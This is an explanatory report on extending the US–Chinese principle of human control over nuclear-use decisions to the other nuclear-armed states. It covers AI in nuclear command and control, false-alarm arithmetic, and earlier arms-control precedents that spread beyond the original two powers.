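# Extending US–Chinese understandings on AI and nuclear weapons to other nuclear states

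## Human control over nuclear weapons and the states concerned

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed having them. In each, very few people can order a nuclear strike. They rely on a network of sensors, communication links, staff and procedures, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), to warn them of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. These networks have used software since the Cold War, and armed forces are now looking at newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI) for the same tasks. In November 2024, in Lima, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is an open question whether the other seven states could adopt that principle, and what they would be promising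 if they did.

The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and the Lima statement covers one of them. Extending it is easier than that number suggests, because a state can promise to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons without a partner. Nine separate declarations would make the same commitments as 36 bilateral agreements. Pairs matter when one government has to decide whether to believe another's promise. Pakistan, for example, has strong reasons to care how India handles a warning of attack, but hardly any to care how France does.

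By mid-2025, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had said explicitly that they intended to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use, according to a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). But each country has its own understanding of "human control", as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. On a strict reading, the machine can do nothing until a person acts (a human "in the loop"), while on a looser one it goes ahead unless a person stops it (a human "on the loop"). Diplomats have argued over similar words for more than ten years in talks on autonomous weapons. In 2025, India and Israel still worried that the favoured phrase left unclear whether control had to cover design and deployment as well as use, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026)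 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

### From warning to launch

"NC3" has different meanings in American and Chinese usage. In American usage, as Su and colleagues describe it, the term covers the whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. Chinese usage refers mainly to the software and applications in command-and-control systems. A promise about "AI in NC3" would therefore cover more under the American definition than under the Chinese one. The sequence of events from warning to launch is easier to define.

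Early warning begins with satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above the horizon. Software has done the first sorting of these signals for decades. According to SIPRI (2024), early-warning systems use rule-based AI, meaning programs that follow rules their developers wrote, to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. These programs are predictable, but people have to keep rewriting their rules as threats change. Machine learning, in which a program extracts statistical patterns from large sets of examples, could cope with fainter or less familiar signals, but nobody can simply read the rule the program used.

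Officers then assess whether the signal is a real attack, where it came from and where it is going. Russia and the United States rely on "dual phenomenology", which requires two independent methods to detect a launch before anyone authorises retaliation (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). AI could merge the data from different sensors, compare them with intelligence on troop and submarine movements, and estimate the probability that the attack is real.

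If checks support the warning, senior officers confer with the leader and the leader's advisers and lay out the options. Decision-support software would be used at this stage to summarise the situation, predict how the enemy would respond and rank the options. Planners prepare most of these options long before a crisis by matching weapons to targets, so AI that helps with peacetime planning shapes the leader's choice even if it is not used during the crisis.

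In the United States, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. In China, that authority rests with the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to a study cited by Saalman (2026) in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. According to the same study, a Chinese launch order would probably go straight from the Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command that would run a conventional campaign. Automation is not new at this stage either. Machines already help to transmit launch orders securely, and the Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system for sending a launch order after an attack on the leadership.

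After crews check the order and launch a missile, software guides it. Some weapons may need much more software. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, so humans could decide to release it long before it reaches a target.

How long all this may take depends on distance. Over distances that are short compared with the size of the Earth, a ballistic missile on its most economical path stays in the air for roughly

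$$t = \sqrt{2R/g}$$

where $R$ is the distance and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 700 kilometres, about the distance from New Delhi to Islamabad, that gives a little over six minutes. For a missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away it gives just under eleven. Over 10,000 kilometres the curvature of the Earth spoils the formula, and the flight takes about half an hour. These are rough figures, since a flatter path is quicker and the formula ignores the powered ascent.

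Warning uses up part of that time. According to a Pentagon report cited by Kristensen and Korda, China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. If every state had warning that fast, a half-hour flight would leave about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, confer, decide and give orders. An eleven-minute flight would leave about seven minutes, and a six-minute flight two or three. Leaders can avoid this deadline if they are willing to fire after the enemy's warheads have landed, which is a reasonable plan for a state with submarines or well-hidden missiles. Part of the time pressure therefore comes from choosing launch on warning, the practice of firing back while the incoming missiles are still in flight.

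Governments keep most details of where they use AI in this sequence secret. Kristensen and Korda think machine learning clearly contributes to many NC3 systems now. They report a working assumption that it mainly does supporting jobs, such as predicting maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used for targeting, launch authority or crisis advice. American commanders describe a role that may be more central. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "integral" to its mission because they help to interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, an arms control campaigner, quoted him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). These data streams could concern spare parts or missile warning, so both accounts may be right.

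None of these uses involves launch authority, the power to order a strike. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire complains that people misstate the principle as "no AI in NC3", which he calls profoundly wrong. He has a point about the wording, since a state could use AI throughout early warning, intelligence analysis, planning and decision support and still keep a promise that covers only the decision to launch, though the promise might then be worth little.

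### Deciding without control

In a hypothetical crisis, a president has seven minutes left, a screen that puts the probability of an attack at 97 per cent, and three responses that a program has ranked. She has full authority to refuse all three, but to do so she needs a reason to doubt the screen. Seven minutes is little time to find one, and everything she knows about the attack has come to her through the earlier steps.

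Shortage of time is the most familiar part of the problem, and AI can make it worse even outside nuclear weapons systems, which is the main subject of SIPRI's 2025 paper. If software speeds up a conventional war, leaders have less time to notice that it is escalating toward nuclear use. Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so a state that attacked one for conventional reasons might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

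In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball describes automation bias as trusting machine-generated analysis over one's own judgement, and thinks that leaders under stress are prone to it. He also worries that a commander who picks from a list generated by an algorithm may never think of an option missing from it, such as a telephone call. Kimball is writing as an advocate, and he gives no measure of how often officers with nuclear duties would behave like this. They train to question their instruments, which should help, but they almost never get to practise under real conditions.

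Opacity makes checking harder still. An analyst can trace a rule-based program's alarm back to the rule that produced it. A large learned model offers no comparable explanation, so an analyst facing a deadline can only believe the alarm or ignore it. The concern extends beyond the West. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who warns that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and create doubt about the system's output in an emergency. Part of Lu's concern is that a leader might disregard a correct warning, which is the opposite of automation bias.

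### How much an alarm tells you

Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will mostly be wrong when it raises the alarm. Some numbers, chosen purely for illustration, show why. Suppose the system gives one verdict a day. On a day without an attack it raises a false alarm one time in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. It catches 99 per cent of real attacks. And suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. When the alarm goes off, the chance that it is real is

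$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.0001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.01$$

or about one per cent. Put differently, a million days would bring about one real attack and a hundred false alarms. An officer who has watched the system get it right every day for twenty years will find this hard to believe at the moment it matters.

If better software made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack would rise only from 1 to 9 per cent. If a second sensor is as good as the first, its errors are unrelated, and both raise the alarm, the chance rises to 99 per cent. This is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology, and it depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also sets off the second, the chance falls back to 9 per cent. A single AI model that merges satellite and radar data before any officer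 has seen them separately could make the errors related in this way, because one flaw in the model would corrupt both.

The result is just as sensitive to the chance of an attack that day. In a grave crisis, that chance might be one in a thousand instead of one in a million. A single alarm from the original system would then be 91 per cent likely to be real, though the true figure is probably lower because forces on the move would also cause more false alarms. A program could not learn the chance of an attack from past cases, because no missile-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack. Somebody has to judge it from politics and from what the other side could hope to gain. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, in part because a real first strike was unlikely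 to consist of a handful of missiles. Petrov had no launch authority, so his case is a reason to want people involved in assessing alarms, several steps before the launch decision that leaders talk about.

### The case for more AI in the warning system

Some people who insist on a human decision also want to use AI extensively in the steps before it. McGuire, for example, expects large benefits for early warning and detection, so long as the final choice stays with the president. The argument is that a leader who gets clearer information sooner has more time to think and less reason to assume the worst. Software that recognises a sensor fault or a satellite launch within seconds could end a false alarm before it reaches anyone with the power to act on it. A state that fears missing a real attack also has reason to keep its forces on hair-trigger alert, and more reliable detection might ease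 that fear.

Chinese scholars have made much the same argument. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report, which held that better reconnaissance gives decision-makers more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. These are the views of individual experts, not the Chinese government, but they suggest that a demand to keep AI out of early warning altogether would meet resistance from more than one government.

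Better surveillance can also help a state find targets. SIPRI's 2024 paper notes that machine learning could improve the tracking of silos, aircraft and mobile launchers. A government that thinks its missiles have become easy to find has a reason to fire them early. Tsinghua researchers proposed hardening silos so that enough missiles survive a first strike, which works for a state with the money and time to do it. The minutes that AI saves give the leader more time to decide only if commanders do not use them up by planning for a faster response.

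The case for AI is a good deal stronger for detection than for advice on how to respond, probably because there is more data on launches than on crises. Missile tests and space launches have provided plenty of examples of climbing rockets, so a learned system might become very good at recognising one. Nuclear crises have been few, as Su and colleagues note, so a system has little data from which to learn what an adversary intends.

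### Nine arsenals and one treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as "nuclear-weapon states". The wider term "nuclear-armed states" covers all nine states that have nuclear weapons. The warhead figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| State | First test | Position under the NPT | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
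|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 0 | 170 | 170 |
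| North Korea | 2006 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | None confirmed | Never joined | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| All nine | | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Some of these numbers are much less certain than others. Neither India nor Pakistan publishes useful information about its stockpile, and *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) treats both estimates as very uncertain. The figures for deployed weapons in China and India are also tentative.

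The legal distinction matters because it determines which states take part in talks. The five nuclear-weapon states consult one another as a group, and they account for ten of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states. Those ten do not include the India–Pakistan or China–India pairs. An agreement limited to "nuclear-weapon states" leaves out four governments that could start a nuclear war, three of which have never accepted the treaty that defines the term.

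The nine nuclear states also differ in how quickly they could launch. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads stand on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. Pakistan appears to store all its warheads apart from their missiles, and India nearly all. Crews would have to fetch and fit these warheads before a launch, which would take time and involve people whatever the software does. A promise of human control would therefore restrict such a state little today, but would restrict it more if the state moved towards quick launch. There are signs of such movement in India and China. India may now occasionally send a submarine out with about a dozen warheads. China, according to the Pentagon, has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is building the sensors it would need to launch before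 an incoming attack lands, although Beijing reaffirmed in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

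## How earlier two-power understandings spread, 1971–2022

Long before Lima, Washington and Moscow had made each other several promises about avoiding nuclear war, and other nuclear-armed states later took up some of them. Four of these promises resemble the Lima statement closely enough to serve as precedents. By 2022, two of the four had spread to all five nuclear-weapon states, but none to all nine nuclear-armed states.

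| What the first two powers agreed | Who followed | Time from first to last | Form | Nuclear-armed states outside it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To prevent and report nuclear accidents (September 1971) | France (1976) and Britain (1977), each with Moscow | 6 years | Separate bilateral agreements | China, Israel, North Korea; India and Pakistan had their own agreement |
| That a nuclear war cannot be won (November 1985) | China, France and Britain (January 2022) | 36 years | Joint statement | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |
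| To give notice of missile launches (May 1988) | Britain and France (2002), China with Russia only (2009), India (2016) | 28 years | Bilateral agreements and a voluntary code | Israel, North Korea; Pakistan had an agreement with India only |
| Not to aim missiles at each other (January 1994) | Britain and China (1994), France (1997), then all five jointly (May 2000) | 6 years | Bilateral and national pledges, then a joint statement | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |

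The understandings spread either when a government made its own version of the agreement with one partner or when all five nuclear-weapon states endorsed the same sentence. The table overstates how common this was because it leaves out the understandings that nobody copied.

### The accident agreement and its copies

The 1971 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the two governments were trying to cap their long-range missiles. The delegations found early on that both sides were worried about accidental war, and they set up a working group on it, according to the historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. The governments signed the agreement on 30 September 1971, eight months before they agreed on any caps.

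In Article 1 each side promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. This is probably the closest Cold War relative of the Lima statement, since it concerns how a state runs its own forces and leaves that state to judge what is enough. The other main articles require each side to notify the other, so they only make sense with a partner. Each side had to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. It also had to report immediately any unidentified objects on its warning screens, or interference with its warning systems, if these could create a risk of war. Each had to announce missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. The agreement took effect on signature, had no end date and provided for no inspections.

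The US–Soviet accident agreement had no clause under which a third country could join. When France showed interest in March 1972, Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1972), in *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement*, reminded Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, that the Americans had kept the text bilateral on purpose. Kissinger told the American ambassador in Paris that the Soviets had tried throughout the talks to word the agreement so that others could join. The Americans had resisted because they suspected a scheme to isolate China, which was unlikely to sign. Kissinger also thought that a multilateral agreement might complicate relations with allies, who hardly needed such procedures among themselves. France was free to negotiate its own agreement with Moscow. The first series of bilateral copies therefore began because Washington had refused to let other countries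 join the original agreement.

France took more than four years to act on this. On 16 July 1976 its foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, and his Soviet counterpart exchanged identical letters. According to a note to *France-Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977), the letters together make up the agreement. The two governments then sent them jointly to the UN Security Council.

Britain took even longer, signing on 10 October 1977, fifteen months after France. According to Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, the MP Frank Allaun asked in July 1976 whether Britain would propose a similar agreement, and a minister replied that the government would study the French one first. Hansard records that when Allaun asked again in November, David Owen promised to tell him once the government had finished considering the matter. When he tried again, in an exchange printed in Hansard's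 *Nuclear weapons east west agreement*, the defence secretary told him that such a treaty needed "the fullest consideration by all those concerned".

All this deliberation was over an agreement that required very little. France and Britain already had hotlines to Moscow, set up in 1966 and 1967 (Hansard, 1982), and a defence minister later said the 1977 agreement further clarified the arrangements for using them (Hansard, 1984). Britain still took six years after the American original to make such a limited promise, which makes the slow pace of later cases less surprising.

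The agreements at least lasted. The Soviet and American governments added a "common understanding" to their 1971 agreement in 1985, and Britain and the Soviet Union cited their own agreement when they improved their hotline in 1987. The 1971 agreement was still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Kissinger's guess about China also proved correct, since Beijing is not known to have signed an equivalent agreement with anyone.

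### Notice before a missile flies

The 1971 promise to announce launches covered only missiles heading towards the other country. On 31 May 1988, in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union widened it to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each country would give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) confirms that Russia and the United States still apply the agreement.

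The notices travel through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, communication offices the two governments had agreed to set up in their capitals the year before. The American centre is staffed around the clock. It now exchanges messages with Russia and more than 50 other partners under 13 treaties and agreements, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Because this channel already exists, a new notification agreement can avoid much of the work of building a reliable one.

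Unlike the other three promises, a promise to give notice of missile launches can be checked by satellite, without inspections. If a state's early-warning satellites detect a launch that its partner didn't announce, the state knows the partner broke the agreement. It has no comparable way to check whether its partner kept a human in charge of a decision.

The practice of notifying other countries of ballistic missile launches spread slowly, through separate two-country agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1988. In December 2000 Washington and Moscow also signed a memorandum on a wider system, which they meant to open to other countries, but they never put it into operation. India and Pakistan made their own agreement in 2005. Russia and China signed one in October 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020.

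The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code that 93 states adopted in November 2002, spread further. Its members promise to publish yearly outlines of their missile and space-launch programmes and to announce launches beforehand. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the first to join, India joined in 2016, and by 2022 the code had more than 140 members. It is only a political commitment, and at first the large powers did not fully comply. Russia suspended its launch notices for a time from 2008, when the United States was not yet sending any.

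China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea stayed out of the code. In 2012 American officials gave representatives of all five nuclear-weapon states, including China, a tour of the centre in Washington and showed them how it handled notices under the code, according to a statement in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). China can therefore hardly have stayed out because it didn't know how such a system works.

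Under the code or a bilateral agreement, 12 of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states had promised each other some form of notice by 2022. Ten were the pairs among the code's five nuclear-armed members, and the other two were Russia–China and India–Pakistan. The United States and China had not made each other any such promise.

### Aiming at the sea

In Moscow on 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May they would stop aiming ballistic missiles at each other's countries. A missile needs target coordinates in its guidance computer, so in practice this meant leaving the coordinates out or setting them to a point in the open ocean. They also declared that they would no longer run their nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

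Similar detargeting pledges soon followed. Britain made one with Russia in February 1994. China and Russia made one that September and also promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. France announced in 1997 that its forces had no designated targets, and Clinton and Jiang Zemin made the last of these separate pledges in Beijing in June 1998. On 1 May 2000, at the NPT review conference in New York, France's ambassador declared on behalf of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at any state.

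By then each of the five had said much the same thing on its own or with a partner, so none had to concede anything new. The statement also avoided the question of when each would use its weapons. Eighteen months earlier, in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the French delegate, Mrs Bourgois, had bluntly rejected a draft resolution, partly because it called for a review of nuclear doctrines, which she called a matter for the nuclear-weapon states' own sovereignty in *Nuclear disarmament* (1998).

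Critics thought detargeting was close to worthless. In a 1997 *Scientific American* article, Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, and his co-authors Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel welcomed the gesture but pointed out that crews could reload the old coordinates within seconds, and that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would switch back to its wartime one. Neither side could check what was in the other's guidance computers. Clinton liked to tell audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children, which was technically true but would have stopped mattering as soon as a crisis began.

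Defenders could point to a small safety gain and a larger political one. The safety gain depends on how the missile is launched. If a technical fault launches an American missile, it is far better for the warhead to fall in the sea than on a target. A rogue crew may be able to enter a target before launching. If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, the order will specify real targets, and the pledge makes no difference. The Oko malfunction of 1983 suggests that false alarms were the most worrying danger.

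The political gain is harder to measure. Britain went beyond the pledge in 1998, when it put its patrolling submarine on several days' notice to fire, which does give leaders more time. Russia threatened to take back the pledge in 2007, when Vladimir Putin warned that Russia would acquire new targets in Europe if the United States built missile defences there. That threat works only if people care about the pledge, so the pledge had presumably acquired some meaning, though perhaps not the intended one. Russia Matters lists the pledge's current status as "unclear".

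A promise of human control has a similar gap. It rules out a machine that launches by itself, which almost no government says it wants, but it does not stop a leader from ordering a launch because of a false alarm. Foreign governments also cannot check from outside whether the promise is being kept.

A pledge to keep launch decisions with people might be harder to reverse than detargeting. Missile crews could restore their targets within seconds because they already had the coordinates and the equipment. A state that has always relied on people to order a launch would need to design, install and test an automatic system before it could break its word, which would probably take years. A state that has already built such a system and keeps it switched off would not face that delay. How closely the pledge resembles detargeting therefore depends on whether each state already has an automatic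 system, which governments usually keep secret.

### The sentence that took 36 years

Reagan had been saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" since 1982. On 21 November 1985, in Geneva, he and Gorbachev adopted the sentence in a joint statement. Their diplomats then put it into the preambles of later agreements, including the 1987 agreement on the risk reduction centres and the 1988 launch-notification agreement, whose text Russian Life (2009) reprints. A preamble states the parties' beliefs and imposes no duties, so they could repeat the sentence without taking on new obligations.

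The Reagan–Gorbachev sentence still spread no further for decades. The five nuclear-weapon states began meeting regularly in 2009, in what became known as the P5 process, but progress was slow. Documents collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies show that the five set up a group to agree on definitions of nuclear terms in 2011 and were preparing to release a first edition of the glossary in 2015. From 2018 Russia pressed the United States to reaffirm the sentence, without success under Donald Trump. Joe Biden and Putin repeated it in June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping did so later that month, leaving Britain and France as the only two of the five that had not.

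On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the next sentence, they affirmed that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war. This addition mattered a good deal to governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, because the first sentence alone could suggest that a threat to use nuclear weapons is irrational. France and Britain base their defence partly on such a threat.

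The five also repeated the detargeting pledge, and each said it intended to maintain and strengthen its national measures against unauthorised or unintended use. This stated intention is very close to Article 1 of the 1971 agreement. China, which had stayed out of the accident agreements, thus accepted their first promise half a century later, but not the duty to report an accident.

Seven weeks after the joint statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. This was a bad result for anyone who had expected the statement to restrain its signatories. But Russia had not broken the statement's wording, because the leaders had not promised to avoid conventional war or nuclear threats.

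The sentence remained useful to other governments. When Biden met Xi in Bali in November 2022, the two leaders repeated it and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, according to the White House. The Chinese account left this out. It is hard to say whether such pressure affected Moscow, but Biden would have had more trouble getting Xi to agree to new wording in the middle of a war than to wording he had already signed.

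### Why other promises stayed behind

Britain and France copied the accident agreement, whose promise to report accidents was relatively easy to accept. In the same years, they rejected a much more demanding Soviet proposal to count their arsenals in the arms limitation talks. PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, gives several reasons for their refusal. Limits would have hindered them from building forces able to survive a first strike, and common ceilings might have made them more dependent on American war plans. Moscow also wanted them to end their nuclear cooperation with the United States, on which Britain relied heavily.

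Undemanding agreements did not always spread. In 1973 Washington and Moscow signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, promising not to threaten or use force against each other and to consult urgently if a nuclear conflict seemed likely. It required no inspections or arms cuts, and Kissinger himself considered it only marginally useful, yet no other nuclear-armed state copied it. This was probably because it dealt with when a state may threaten force, which is central to deterrence, while the accident agreement dealt with events that nobody wanted.

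On that test, other nuclear states should accept human control over launch decisions fairly readily. It requires no cuts or inspections, and leaders have their own reasons for not wanting a machine or a junior officer to start a war. The wording is a greater worry, because the five were able to adopt the 1985 sentence without agreeing on what counts as winning, whereas "human control" raises questions about which steps and which software it covers. A short text that left those questions open would be easier to join but would commit states to less.

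Timing seems to have mattered as well. Detargeting reached all five in six years, when relations among them were unusually good. At that pace, the Lima principle would reach them around the end of 2030. But four cases are too few for a forecast, and the 1985 sentence gained its last signatures when relations between Russia and the West were already very bad.

Better relations among the five would still not bring in the other four nuclear-armed states. Both statements that united the five came out of meetings tied to the NPT, which India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Two neighbours can avoid this difficulty by copying an agreement bilaterally, since nobody has to rule on their nuclear status. India and Pakistan did this for launch notices and later for accidents.

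In December 2019 the American official Christopher Ford proposed a way to combine the two routes. In *The P5, the “N5,” and the NPT Review Conference* (2019) he noted that the five-power meetings leave out India and Pakistan, whose arms race he thought was perhaps the most likely source of a nuclear war. He suggested that the five, acting as permanent members of the UN Security Council rather than as the NPT's recognised nuclear powers, could meet India and Pakistan in a "P5 + 2". The same five governments would attend in either capacity, but nobody could take a Security Council members' invitation as recognition of India's or Pakistan's nuclear status under the treaty. Ford's proposal did not include Israel or North Korea.

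## The American, British and French pledge, 2022 onward

In a working paper dated 29 July 2022 for the NPT review conference in New York, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. They wrote the paper without Russia or China, and it went further than the statement all five powers had signed that January.

The promise did not require the three governments to change policy. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by the US Congress, advised the US government to publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Russia and China for the same commitment. The three governments probably found it easier to agree on a text because it affirmed existing policy. For the same reason, the promise is poor evidence that any of them gave something up.

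### Three texts in 2022

Britain published its pledge first, in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of June 2022. The government promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. A launch by an officer acting without orders would break this promise even though a human had decided on it, because no political leader had. The ministry did not propose to keep AI out of these systems. It worried that AI could encourage escalation at machine speed, but thought that better modelling might also lead to better-informed decisions and fewer miscalculations. It "strongly" encouraged "other nuclear states", a phrase broad enough to include India and Pakistan, to make a similar commitment.

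*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, followed about six weeks later. In the seventh of its nine points on reducing nuclear risks, the three governments promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

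The American version appeared in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of nuclear policy. It has nearly the same wording, but promises a human "in the loop" and refers to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so it also covers the end of a nuclear war. The Pentagon published the review on 27 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). It had sent Congress a classified version in March, so the American wording may be older than the joint paper.

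### What the wording covers

"Informing" is the most demanding word in the joint pledge because it extends the promise to steps before the decision. On an ordinary reading, these include assessing a warning, providing intelligence to the leader and using software to rank possible responses. If a program merged satellite and radar data and sent the president a probability of attack that no officer had checked, the president would still decide, but the three governments would struggle to reconcile this with their promise. "Executing" covers the steps after the decision, such as authenticating the order, sending it and firing the missile.

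The pledge also does not define "critical", so each government can judge for itself which actions count. A program that discards most sensor readings before an officer sees the rest could count as performing a critical action or a routine one. Nor does the pledge specify how much human involvement is enough, so an officer who approves every alert within two seconds might count as involved. The original text uses "employment", the military term for use, so the pledge may not cover raising the alert level, sending out mobile launchers or choosing targets in peacetime, although all of these affect what a leader can do later.

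The joint pledge does not mention AI. This is arguably a strength, because governments can accept the pledge without first agreeing on what AI is, and it covers old rule-based programs as well as learned models.

A British custom shows why it matters that the pledge covers execution. Each new prime minister writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister may decide years in advance, and a commander who opens the letter carries out the instruction. This seems to satisfy the 2022 wording. If Britain replaced the letter and the commander with a program that followed the prime minister's instructions once certain conditions were met, a human would still have made the decision, but nobody would be involved in executing it. The joint pledge would rule out such a program, while a promise that only humans decide might not.

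Human control is also worth little without time to exercise it. In the same list, the three governments promise procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. The Pentagon says that leaders would have time to deliberate fully in the most plausible scenarios, and that the United States does not rely on launching under attack, though it keeps the ability to do so. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden’s Nuclear Posture Review* gives the Pentagon some credit for this but objects that a president could still have only ten minutes to decide. Both may be right, since the Pentagon is describing likely scenarios and ten minutes is the worst case.

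### The clause that disappeared

On 16 February 2023 the United States tried to extend the pledge to other states by presenting a Political Declaration on military AI and inviting other governments to endorse it. It did so in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023) describes the declaration as non-binding guidelines that build on existing Pentagon policy. One guideline, which Inside Unmanned Systems reprinted, repeated the nuclear sentence from the joint paper almost word for word. The main change was that "we will", which referred to the three governments, became "States should".

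Under the clause, a state could use AI at every step as long as people stayed in control and involved, but some readers took it to be stricter. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described it as a call to keep AI from any involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* came closer, reporting that AI should not control the critical actions.

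On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By then the declaration no longer included the nuclear clause, and none of the ten measures in the later text of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* mentions nuclear weapons. Under the two that come closest, states should have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications" and should train the people who use or approve military AI to guard against automation bias. Both would be sensible rules for a missile-warning centre, but a government could endorse them without having such a centre in mind.

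The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, urged the United States to "push for consensus" on the nuclear norms it had removed. This suggests that not all other governments had agreed to them, and they may have had good reasons. Most potential signatories have no nuclear weapons, so the clause would have committed them to little. Those that want to ban nuclear weapons would have had to sign a sentence that treated the use of these weapons as a sovereign decision. American officials may also have preferred to raise the subject directly with the governments that mattered most. Two weeks after Harris's announcement, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. These explanations are inferences, and more than one could be true.

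American officials kept repeating the principle after the clause was dropped. Dropping it left the declaration with more signatories but less content on nuclear weapons. By May 2024 it had 54 endorsers, drawn from every regional group at the United Nations, but China was not among them. This might suggest that a declaration for all states is the wrong place to extend the 2022 pledge, at least if the aim is to bind the nine nuclear-armed states.

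### The request to Russia and China

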